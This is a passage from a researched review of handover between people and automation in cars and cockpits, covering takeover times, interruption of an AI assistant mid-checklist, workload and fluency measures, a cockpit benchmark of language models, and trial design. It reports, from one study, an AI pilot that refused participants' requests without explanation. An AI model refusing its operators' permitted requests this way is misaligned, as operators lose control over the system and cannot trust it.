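In experiments used to recommend a time allowance, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended allowance added another 6 seconds. A longer allowance isn't always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

Drivers can also take control before they understand the traffic. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people in a simulator for *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. The table shows how long it took for 90% of the most distracted drivers to reach each stage after a takeover request.

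| What the drivers had done | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 |
| Put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| Checked a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

These drivers received control several seconds before they had much of the information. The simulated car was travelling at 120 kilometres an hour, or about 170 metres every five seconds.

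The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a similar problem among 97 drivers in two simulators. Rules for automated lane-keeping give a driver ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. Some participants took longer, though nobody had told them about the limit. Others took over quickly but didn't stop what they were doing. Only 15.5% of drivers at one site and 43.5% at the other fully disengaged from a film on a mounted phone, compared with over 90% at both sites for a magazine. Drivers rarely checked their mirrors after the request.

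A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This correlation doesn't prove that haste caused the crashes. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner, but their awareness explained little of the variation in takeover times. An experimenter who measures only takeover time could easily miss that a driver has taken the wheel without understanding the situation.

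### Whether a person who never leaves is safer

Concurrent work seems to avoid the out-of-the-loop problem. A pilot who keeps flying while the assistant shuts down the engine never leaves the task, and so has less to catch up on. This argument holds only if people who are present are paying attention, both parties know who is doing what, and people notice when control shifts gradually.

Several findings support the general idea. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, takeovers averaged 2.14 seconds from Level 2 and 2.80 seconds from Level 3 and above. The higher levels were still slower after the researchers accounted for urgency and visual distractions. But only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2, and the analysis excluded studies in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel, which would have been closer to concurrent control. Irons and colleagues cite evidence that people recover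 better from a failure if they have been actively involved in the decisions. The simulator study that Abbink cites, in which the automation failed before a curve, also supports the idea.

Some people also stay attentive when they don't have to steer. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The assessors kept scanning the traffic and took control 43 times without being asked. But they were unusually skilled, and the researchers had asked them to monitor the system and describe their thoughts aloud. Someone driving alone on a familiar commute lacks their training and has no researcher listening.

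Other evidence is less encouraging. In Kuehn and colleagues' simulator, even the drivers who were monitoring the automation reacted more slowly than those who had been driving manually. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partial automation as mixed.

The newest large study, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), analysed 6,206 real takeovers from Level 2 systems while drivers were staying in their lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the system disengaged. This is weak evidence of concurrent control, because the median gap was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake often switches the system off.

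Danger often increased after these drivers took over. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

Braking has to be hard enough before the time to collision starts to rise. By Wang and Zhou's derivation, this happens when:

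deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead > closing speed² ÷ gap

Suppose the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is three seconds. For that time to start rising, the driver has to slow down, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than 10² ÷ 30, or about 3.3 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at 2 metres per second squared has taken control, but the time to collision is still falling.

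The study doesn't show that Level 2 caused this danger, because it had no comparison group of people driving manually in the same situations. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that many were paying attention. But all 6,206 cases are takeovers, so they exclude drivers who should have intervened but never noticed. The study therefore can't establish how often drivers who are present fail to pay attention.

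### Knowing who is doing what

A concurrent partnership can involve many small handovers. After the engine failure, the pilot and the assistant could divide four jobs (the flying, the shutdown, the radio and the choice of airport) in 16 ways, assuming that each job belongs entirely to one of them. Both need to work from the same division. If the pilot thinks the assistant has the radio and the assistant has assigned it to the pilot, nobody declares the emergency. If both take on the same job, they make duplicate radio calls or simultaneous inputs on the flight controls.

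People can lose track of the current mode even when there are only a few. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers were confused about the mode after a transition from Level 3. A list of jobs and their owners, like DARWIN's task display, would help a pilot who has time to look at it. Otherwise the crew could apply its protocol to each job separately, with phrases such as "I have the radio". This would mean more talking, so it makes sense to reserve it for jobs where confusion would be dangerous.

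Taking back one job at a time gives a person longer to catch up, but people may not notice when control of a single job changes little by little. In the China Airlines accident of 1985, the autopilot held the wings level against the uneven thrust by moving the controls further and further, while the crew concentrated on the engine failure and the falling speed. When the autopilot could move the controls no further, the aircraft began to roll, and the captain had to deal with a problem that had built up without the crew noticing.

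An assistant could have warned the crew that it was nearing its limit. Even so, transferring whole jobs in clear steps is probably safer than continuously changing how one job is shared. The pilot might take back the radio, then the checklist, and confirm each one.

### Stopping the assistant halfway through a shutdown

Suppose the assistant is securing the left engine of a propeller aircraft when the oil pressure in the right engine starts to fall. The damaged left engine might still provide some thrust, so the pilot says "stop". To decide what to do next, the pilot needs to know which steps are finished, which are pending, and which are irreversible. The checklist below is invented, and real ones differ between aircraft.

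| Step on the left engine | When the pilot says "stop" | Whether the pilot can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce power to idle | Done | Yes, at once |
| Turn the propeller blades edge-on | Under way | Perhaps, but slowly |
| Cut off the fuel | Pending | Only if the engine restarts |
| Discharge the fire extinguisher | Pending | No |
| Switch off the generator | Pending | Yes |

The propeller is harder to hand over because its movement is only partly complete, and blades stuck halfway could produce more drag than blades in either final position. "Stop" is also ambiguous, because the pilot might want the assistant to pause, undo its work or hand over the checklist. The assistant should start no new steps, finish or reverse any movement that would be dangerous to leave incomplete, and then find out which the pilot meant.

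A strictly turn-taking assistant might not process "stop" until it had finished the checklist, including cutting off the fuel and using the extinguisher. A better one would take each step as a separate turn and listen between steps. It could then report, "Stopped. Power idle. Propeller still moving. Fuel on. Extinguisher not used. Generator on." At 150 words a minute, those 13 words take about five seconds. The pilot gets the full status in one message and can repeat the important parts back, but has to listen while a second engine is failing.

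A concurrent assistant would have marked each step on a screen as it worked, and would hear "stop" during a step. It could then say only "propeller still moving, fuel on", which takes about two seconds. This saves time only if the pilot followed the earlier steps. A pilot who had been watching the speed and pressing the rudder might have seen none of them, and would have to read the list or ask. The assistant shouldn't assume the pilot knows something just because it displayed it.

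The A330 study by Saunders and colleagues provides some evidence for that warning, because a pilot who had been watching the system still had to work out where to resume its checklist. The study can't show whether a concurrent or a turn-taking assistant hands over better. A sensible design would probably combine them. The assistant would keep an up-to-date list on the screen while it worked, and pause for the pilot's agreement before doing anything irreversible. When the pilot interrupted, it would switch to strict turns, state what had changed and wait for the pilot to say "I have the checklist".

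Someone also has to remember the pending steps. The Northwest crew in Detroit never returned to their interrupted checklist. An assistant that keeps following the flight could remind the pilot about the generator once the aircraft was under control. If the pilot hands the checklist back, the assistant should check the position of each lever before continuing. If the pilot has restored the power in the meantime, resuming at the next step would cut off the fuel to a running engine.

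### When the pilot can't carry on

Handover can also go from person to machine. An overloaded pilot can say "take the radio" but may have little time to give a turn-taking assistant the briefing it needs on what the controller has asked for and where the aircraft is going. A concurrent assistant that has been listening to the radio and reading the instruments already has most of this information, though answers from its background work may be out of date. It may also not know the pilot's plan, because a pilot dealing with a failing engine doesn't announce every intention.

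In interviews for *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation*, by Minaskan, Alban-Dromoy and colleagues, pilots said they didn't want to hand over everything to an assistant and preferred information that would help them decide. For the experiment that followed, 22 pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone to Bremen, with a blocked runway, an electrical failure and dwindling fuel. Depending on the group, pilots had no assistant, one that answered only on request, one that volunteered information, or one that also explained its reasoning. A person secretly played the assistant.

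Pilots with the assistant that explained itself reported the best situation awareness, but neither awareness nor workload differed significantly between the groups. The groups had only five to seven pilots each, and the one that reported the best awareness had a mean age of 48, compared with 28 to 36 for the others. On-request and proactive help differ in who initiates it, which isn't the same as concurrency. Because the assistant couldn't press buttons or take over, the experiment tested the transfer of information but not of control.

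A pilot who loses consciousness can't brief anyone or say "you have control", so the assistant must already have all the information it needs. This is the strongest argument for an assistant that perceives continuously. The assistant also needs a plan in advance. A lone pilot could agree with it before take-off on where the aircraft should land in such an emergency, and update that choice during the flight.

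The assistant must also recognise when the pilot can't respond. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recalls that when autopilots arrived, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor pilots instead of the other way round. Reliable detection is difficult because incapacitation is extremely rare. Minaskan and colleagues cite a rate among US airline pilots of 0.045 cases per 100,000 flying hours, or one in about 2.2 million hours. If a monitor detected every real case but also wrongly declared a pilot incapacitated once in 100,000 hours, it would raise about 22 false alarms for each real case.

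Human crews reduce this risk by asking. Under a common rule, a pilot who fails to respond to two challenges may be incapacitated, and the other pilot takes over. An assistant could do the same, with a deadline for the reply that depends on the danger. Near the ground it might have only a few seconds, and a pilot who is concentrating hard may be slow to answer. If the aircraft is stable in cruise, the assistant has time to ask again, contact people on the ground and keep watching before it takes control.

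The pilot may then wake up and say "I have control". An assistant that always obeys those words could give the aircraft to someone too confused to fly it, while one that refuses could lock out a pilot who was only slow to reply. Asking the pilot to read back the altitude and heading would test whether they have taken in any of the information, but the designer still has to decide who flies if the answer is wrong.

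## How to measure the effects of concurrent interaction

A concurrent assistant might help a pilot shut down a failed engine sooner and feel less busy, while leaving the pilot less aware of what the aircraft is doing. No single measure would reveal all three effects. Most available methods come from research on older automation or on robots in workshops, and researchers have rarely used them to compare concurrent and turn-taking assistants.

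### Rating the workload

The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s and has six scales. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, describe the full procedure. Participants see all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight. They also rate the task on each scale from 0 to 100, and the score is a weighted average:

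workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

The table gives hypothetical answers from a pilot after an engine failure. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating is bad on all six scales.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
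| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1,090, so the score is 73. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average of the ratings, which would be 60 here. In a small online survey by Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, weighting raised the average score of seven people from 52 to 65. Comparing the pairs also roughly doubled the median time to fill in the questionnaire, from 81 seconds to 156.

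*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviews 550 articles about the index, which Hart helped develop. In the 29 studies that compared the weighted score with the plain average, the plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Whichever version experimenters use, they should choose it before seeing the data.

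Hart also warns that people rate a task partly by comparison with what they have just done, and that there is no agreed score above which workload is too high. Ratings can also diverge from performance, since a pilot may do a hard task well but with an unacceptable workload, and watching a quiet display can feel surprisingly demanding.

For concurrent assistants, the worst problem is probably that pilots give one rating for the whole flight, which can hide a busier first minute. Researchers could play back that minute and ask for a separate rating, but the pilot would be relying on memory.

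### Spare capacity, eyes and heartbeats

A secondary task measures workload as it changes. During the main task, the pilot also does something small, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The researcher compares the pilot's response times and missed lights with those from the secondary task alone. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves the pilot less spare capacity.

Asking the pilot to respond to a signal as an extra task adds to their workload, and a pilot in trouble may sensibly ignore it. The task can also bias a comparison between assistants. If the signal is a tone, it will interfere more with an assistant that talks than with one that uses a display, which wouldn't happen on a real flight. Timing the pilot's replies to routine calls from air traffic control avoids adding an artificial task, but it only works if the assistant isn't handling the radio.

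Eye trackers use cameras to estimate where a person is looking. Typical measures are the time before the pilot first looks at the failed engine's instruments, the share of time spent looking at each display, and the longest gap between looks at the airspeed. However, people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. An assistant that reads the airspeed aloud may also reduce glances at the gauge while leaving the pilot just as well informed.

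Researchers can also record heart rate, pupil size or brain activity and compare them with each pilot's resting values. These measures are continuous and don't require the pilot to answer questions. But pupils respond to light as well as to mental effort, and talking changes breathing and therefore heart rate. If one assistant prompts more conversation than the other, a difference in heart rate may partly reflect the talking.

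### Testing what the pilot knows

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) pauses a simulation at unpredictable moments and blanks the displays. The pilot then answers questions that test each part of situation awareness, such as "Which engine has failed?" or "How high will the aircraft be in a minute?" The score is the percentage of correct answers, usually calculated separately for each kind of question.

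SAGAT relies on memory, so it can underrate a pilot who doesn't remember the fuel level but knows exactly where to find it. Freezing the simulation also relieves the time pressure and interrupts any exchange between pilot and assistant. The researcher has to freeze the assistant too, or it will keep ranking airports while the pilot answers questions.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The pilot gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when ready. The time the pilot takes to accept measures workload, and the time from hearing the question to answering it correctly measures situation awareness.

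A SPAM question interrupts the pilot and may draw their attention to something they had neglected. The busiest pilots may never accept a question, in which case data are missing for the moments that matter most. The pilot might also ask the AI assistant for the answer, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether that counts as the pilot's awareness or only the team's.

### Errors, response times and hidden assistants

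The simulator's records show what the pilot did and when. To score the pilot's actions, researchers need a list of what counts as an error, a starting point such as the first visible sign of engine trouble, and a deadline for the right action. To study overlap, they also need the start and end times of every message and control movement, measured on the same clock, because a list of events in order can't show whether the pilot changed course before the assistant had finished speaking.

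Average response times can be misleading if they leave out people who never respond. Suppose all eight pilots in one group act after 20 seconds, while six in another group act after 15 seconds and two never act. The second group has the better average, but two of its pilots crash. The share of pilots who act correctly before the deadline is a better measure of success. This measure doesn't show why the others failed, which is one reason to use questions and eye tracking as well.

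Researchers can test an assistant that hasn't been built yet by running a Wizard of Oz trial, in which a hidden person plays the assistant's part. Minaskan and colleagues did this in their single-pilot experiment. The hidden person watches the same displays as the participant and sends messages, often in a synthetic voice, while the participant believes they come from software. Researchers score the trial as they would any other.

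A trial in which a hidden person plays the assistant can make a concurrent assistant look safer than the real one would be, because a person understands half-finished sentences well and is unlikely to make up a runway. The person is also slower than software at some things, and can't compare 20 airports while holding a conversation. Using prepared messages and recording the person's own delays and mistakes both reduce these differences, but the method can't show how pilots will cope with the errors typical of a language model.

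### Measuring fluency

Research on human-robot collaboration has produced measures designed specifically for people and machines that work together. Guy Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency* (2019) defines fluency as "the coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team, and examines four objective measures of it. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, in *MAD-TN*, define them as follows:

- concurrent activity, the time when both are active
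- human idle time, when the person isn't carrying out an action
- machine idle time, when the machine isn't
- functional delay, the time between one party finishing a task and the other starting a task that depends on it

Functional delay is negative if the second party starts before the first has finished, as when a robot reaches for a part before the person has put it down. Researchers usually report all four measures as percentages of the total time. According to *Grip-that-there* (2021), a study of ways to divide work between people and robots, researchers treat low idle time and high concurrent activity as signs of fluency.

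Here is an invented log of one minute after an engine failure.

| Who | Action | Start (seconds) | End (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Steadies the aircraft | 0 | 20 |
| Assistant | Identifies the failed engine | 2 | 7 |
| Assistant | Declares the emergency by radio | 7 | 22 |
| Pilot | Confirms the engine and shuts it down | 24 | 44 |
| Assistant | Ranks the airports | 26 | 50 |
| Pilot | Chooses an airport | 52 | 60 |

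The pilot and the assistant are both active from 2 to 20 seconds and from 26 to 44 seconds, so they are active concurrently for 36 of the 60 seconds (60%). The pilot is idle for 12 seconds (20%) and the assistant for 16 (27%).

Two of the pilot's tasks depend on the assistant's work. The pilot starts the shutdown 17 seconds after the assistant identifies the engine, and starts choosing an airport 2 seconds after the ranking is ready. The functional delay is therefore 19 seconds, or 32%. That seems harsh, because the pilot spent 13 of those seconds steadying the aircraft. Isaacson and colleagues propose a finer measure that separates the time a partner is too busy to use a finished result from the time the partner takes to act once free. By that measure, the pilot's delay once free is 6 seconds.

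The scores also depend on what counts as an action. In *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot was idle for an average of 31% of an assembly task, including time it spent using its sensors to check whether the person had finished. A cockpit assistant that was only listening to the radio and watching the instruments would count as idle by the same rule, although monitoring is one of its most useful jobs.

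### Why a fluent team can still crash

Suppose the assistant in the log identified the wrong engine and the pilot shut it down without noticing the mistake. The times in the log and the fluency scores would stay the same, but the aircraft would have no power. The pilot might have caught the mistake by stopping for five seconds to check the instruments. Unless the researcher logged that check as an action, it would have increased the pilot's idle time and the functional delay, making the safer team look less fluent.

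Concurrent activity also doesn't require the two parties to respond to each other. The surveyors who measure opposite ends of a field all day would score close to 100%. To measure concurrent interaction as defined here, researchers would also need to count how often one party's action changed what the other was doing before the other had finished. An assistant that talks constantly would score high on concurrent activity even if it and the user rarely affected what each other did.

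Fluency scores don't predict well how fluent a team seems. Hoffman showed people videos of a simulated human-robot team. Isaacson and colleagues report that in that study, functional delay correlated most strongly with how fluent the team appeared, while concurrent activity and robot idle time had no significant correlation. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with videos of a real robot, and about 50 people rated each set. Most ratings hardly changed with the timing. The clearest exception was that viewers found the team more fluent when the human and robot spent more time working simultaneously and less time idle together.

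The viewers in both studies only watched the task, and nothing bad happened if the robot was late. The questionnaire also needs more testing. An expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found that Hoffman had reported its reliability and tested its validity, but hadn't tested its factor structure. That test would help show whether the questionnaire's statements measure a single quality.

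The simplest precaution is to measure safety separately from fluency. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) reports fluency scores and also counts how often the robot and the person come dangerously close. In a cockpit, researchers could count wrong switches, missed deadlines and speeds below the safe minimum.

### Fluency on a surveillance flight

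In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly studied fluency in turn-by-turn manufacturing tasks. For flight, they define it more broadly, as a combination of trust, situation awareness, workload, perceived performance and interaction. Their definition includes none of Hoffman's four timings, so a "fluent" team in their study isn't necessarily fluent in Hoffman's sense.

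The 27 participants, nearly all without flying experience, looked for ships from the cabin of a simulated aircraft flown by an AI pilot. Each completed eight scenarios, which combined four kinds of AI behaviour with a low or high task load. The person could redirect the aircraft while it was searching, so the work was partly concurrent, but the experiment had no turn-taking version.

After each scenario, participants rated their workload and answered one question about the situation, such as how many ships of a certain type had appeared. They answered 79% of these questions correctly under low load and 61% under high load. They rated their workload higher under high load, but their heart-rate variability did not clearly change, so a researcher who measured only heart-rate variability would have missed the difference they reported.

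Participants were most frustrated by an AI pilot that could refuse their requests without explanation, which the researchers called "collaborative" behaviour. But this pilot also received the highest average ratings for performance, so its fluency score would depend on whether a researcher gave more weight to frustration or to performance.

Trust, situation awareness, perceived performance and interaction were not notably related to mission length or aircraft damage. People who reported more mental demand had longer missions, with a correlation of 0.37. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but a correlation of that size among 27 people has a p-value of about 0.06. The analysis may have treated each person's eight scenarios as coming from different people. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that less fluency will probably make missions less effective. This is plausible, but their results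 give it little support.

Mission results can also conflict. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (2024), by the same team, reports that an AI pilot that avoided enemy ships by itself reduced damage to the aircraft but made missions longer. Researchers have to decide in advance how much delay they will accept for less damage, because otherwise they can call almost any result a success.

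### A cockpit that waits for the model

Some researchers test the AI without a person. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Its 73 tasks involve two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper Seminole. The model acts as the pilot monitoring. It reads instruments and operates switches and levers through software commands, while an imaginary captain flies the aircraft.

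A run succeeds only if the model achieves every goal of the procedure and never breaks a safety rule. Breaking a rule fails the run even if the model later corrects the mistake. The goals and the 259 safety rules come from the aircraft's handbooks. One rule forbids shutting down the working engine. Each model attempted each task three times.

Success rates ranged from 12.3% for the weakest model to 72.6% for GPT-5.6-sol. Two-thirds of all failed runs achieved the most important goals but left something else undone. Only 20 of the 1,604 failed runs completed the procedure but broke a safety rule.

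The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.6-sol completed only 53.4% of the tasks on all three attempts. When it left out a step in a failed run, it carried out that step in at least one other attempt at the same task 88% of the time. This figure ranged from 44% to 89% across the 12 models. A pilot who had seen the assistant complete a procedure twice would have little reason to expect it to skip a step the third time.

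Success also varied with the type of emergency. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 97% of runs where one of the Seminole's engines failed in flight, but in only 8% where one caught fire. Several models closed a cooling flap on the burning engine to starve the fire of air, contrary to the handbook.

Yuan and colleagues gave the models no handbook or checklist to consult. A real cockpit assistant would have both, and newer models may do better, so 72.6% is not a good estimate of how often such an assistant would succeed. The models' omissions are still a reason to have ordinary software check that every step is complete.

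The benchmark can't test whether a model responds too late, because its cockpit changes only when the model sets a control. The speed doesn't drop and the fire doesn't spread while the model generates a response. A run ends when the model signals that it has finished or after 48 decision turns, however long those turns last. A model that responds in two seconds and one that responds in two minutes could therefore get the same score.

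The benchmark also can't test overlap, because the captain gives an instruction at the start and never intervenes, and the model may not ask questions. Nobody says "stop" halfway through a shutdown or moves a lever the model was about to move. The benchmark could cover some of this if the aircraft's condition changed as time passed and a scripted captain sometimes spoke or acted during a run.

A script still wouldn't get startled or misunderstand a message. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing in three stages: the AI alone, then substitutes for human teamwork such as simulated users, and finally real participants when a system is close to use. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and human biases. AeroCopilotBench belongs to the first stage, but finding out whether pilots do better with a concurrent assistant requires the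 third.

### An experiment that varies only the timing

The missing experiment would randomly assign pilots to one of two versions of an assistant that differ only in when they take in information and respond. Each pilot would fly a twin-engined simulator alone. Both versions would use the same model, instruments, radio and voice, and have the same limit on how much they could say per minute.

The turn-taking version would wait for the pilot to finish, then take in nothing new until it had finished its own turn. The concurrent version would keep listening and reading the instruments while it worked, and could change or stop what it was doing. Both could offer information unasked, but the turn-taking version would wait for a gap.

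A third group could use an assistant that takes in information continuously but speaks only when no one else is speaking. This would help show whether any benefit comes from more current information or from overlapping speech, but it would require 50% more pilots.

After practising to a set standard, each pilot would fly 12 short flights. Engines would fail on some of them, and the assistant would work through the shutdown, with the pilot confirming the engine before any irreversible step. On ten flights, the assistant would make no deliberate mistakes. The other two would test the main risks:

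- On one, the assistant would name the wrong engine, because the researchers had swapped two of its sensor readings but left the pilot's displays correct.
- On the other, it would stop without warning halfway through the shutdown, and the pilot would have to finish the job.

Half the pilots would face the wrong identification first and half would face the sudden handover first, since either event could make them more watchful afterwards. One error in 12 flights is far too many for a real assistant, but at a rate of one in 1,000, the researchers would need an impractical number of flights to observe any errors. If the assistant were wrong on every other flight, pilots would quickly learn to distrust it.

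The researchers would publish their choice of main outcome before the first flight, such as the share of pilots who shut down the healthy engine after the wrong identification. Secondary outcomes could include the time to the next correct step after the handover, steps omitted or repeated, the lowest airspeed, and replies to the controller in the first minute. Workload ratings and fluency scores could help explain the results, but the researchers shouldn't use them to judge which version is safer.

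Choosing the main outcome in advance matters because an experiment like this measures many outcomes. If researchers tested 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and timing affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Why eight pilots per group is too few

Suppose 40% of pilots with the turn-taking assistant would shut down the wrong engine, compared with 20% of those with the concurrent one. (These rates are invented.) An approximate formula gives the number of pilots needed:

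pilots per group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.4 and 0.2, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.04 = 78.5, so each group needs 79 pilots.

| Error rate with turn-taking assistant | Error rate with concurrent assistant | Pilots per group |
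|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 79 |
| 20% | 10% | 197 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |

The diversion study by Zhang and colleagues had only eight pilots per group. If one pilot in the concurrent group shut down the wrong engine, six in the other group would have to make the same error for the difference to be significant on Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small samples. If the true error rates were 40% and 20%, the test would detect the difference only about 5% of the time.

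With eight pilots per group, a result is significant only if the groups differ by at least five pilots, or 62.5 percentage points. Any significant result would therefore make the 20-point difference look more than three times as large as it is.

Measures of time usually need fewer pilots. If the concurrent assistant saved 10 seconds on average and individual times had a standard deviation of 15 seconds, 36 pilots per group would be enough. Workload studies can use even fewer pilots by having each one fly with both versions, which removes much of the variation between people. This doesn't work well for the wrong-engine test, because a pilot who has already caught the assistant making that mistake will be looking for it.

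Recruiting 158 pilots, nearly five times as many as in the diversion study, would be expensive. Several laboratories could share the work by running the same flights and combining their results. Small studies are still useful for finding confusing messages or faulty equipment before the main experiment, but they can't establish which version causes fewer rare errors.

### From experiments to certification

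Even a large experiment can't prove that an assistant is safe enough to certify. If none of 79 pilots shut down the wrong engine, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. So regulators also use human-factors requirements, which specify what a design must provide and what evidence its developers need.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes several sets of requirements. EASA's CS 25.1302 requires cockpit controls and displays to suit their users in normal operation, in emergencies and when equipment is degraded. In air traffic control, a process from Europe's SESAR research programme breaks broad topics, such as teamwork and communication, into measurable requirements. Developers then use the evidence for each one to argue that people can work safely with the system.

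These sets mostly predate AI assistants, so Kirwan compiled 165 new requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the system. Developers are meant to apply them throughout design. At the concept stage, they decide who is responsible for what. They then test prototypes in realistic simulations, and deal with training and staffing before the system enters service. Kirwan considers monitoring especially important in the first 6 to 12 months of use.

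Requirements like these can make designers consider a problem early, but designers still need experiments to set the limits. For example, the requirement "the pilot can interrupt the assistant" is too vague to test. A testable version would state how quickly the assistant must stop, during which tasks, and what condition it must leave the controls in.

Complacency is harder to turn into a requirement, because nobody can yet predict when a particular design will cause it. Kirwan suggests simulations that last months instead of days, so researchers can observe how people's behaviour changes as they get used to an AI. For example, a pilot who carefully checks the assistant's choice of engine on the first day may stop doing so after 200 correct answers, and the 12-flight experiment would miss such a change.
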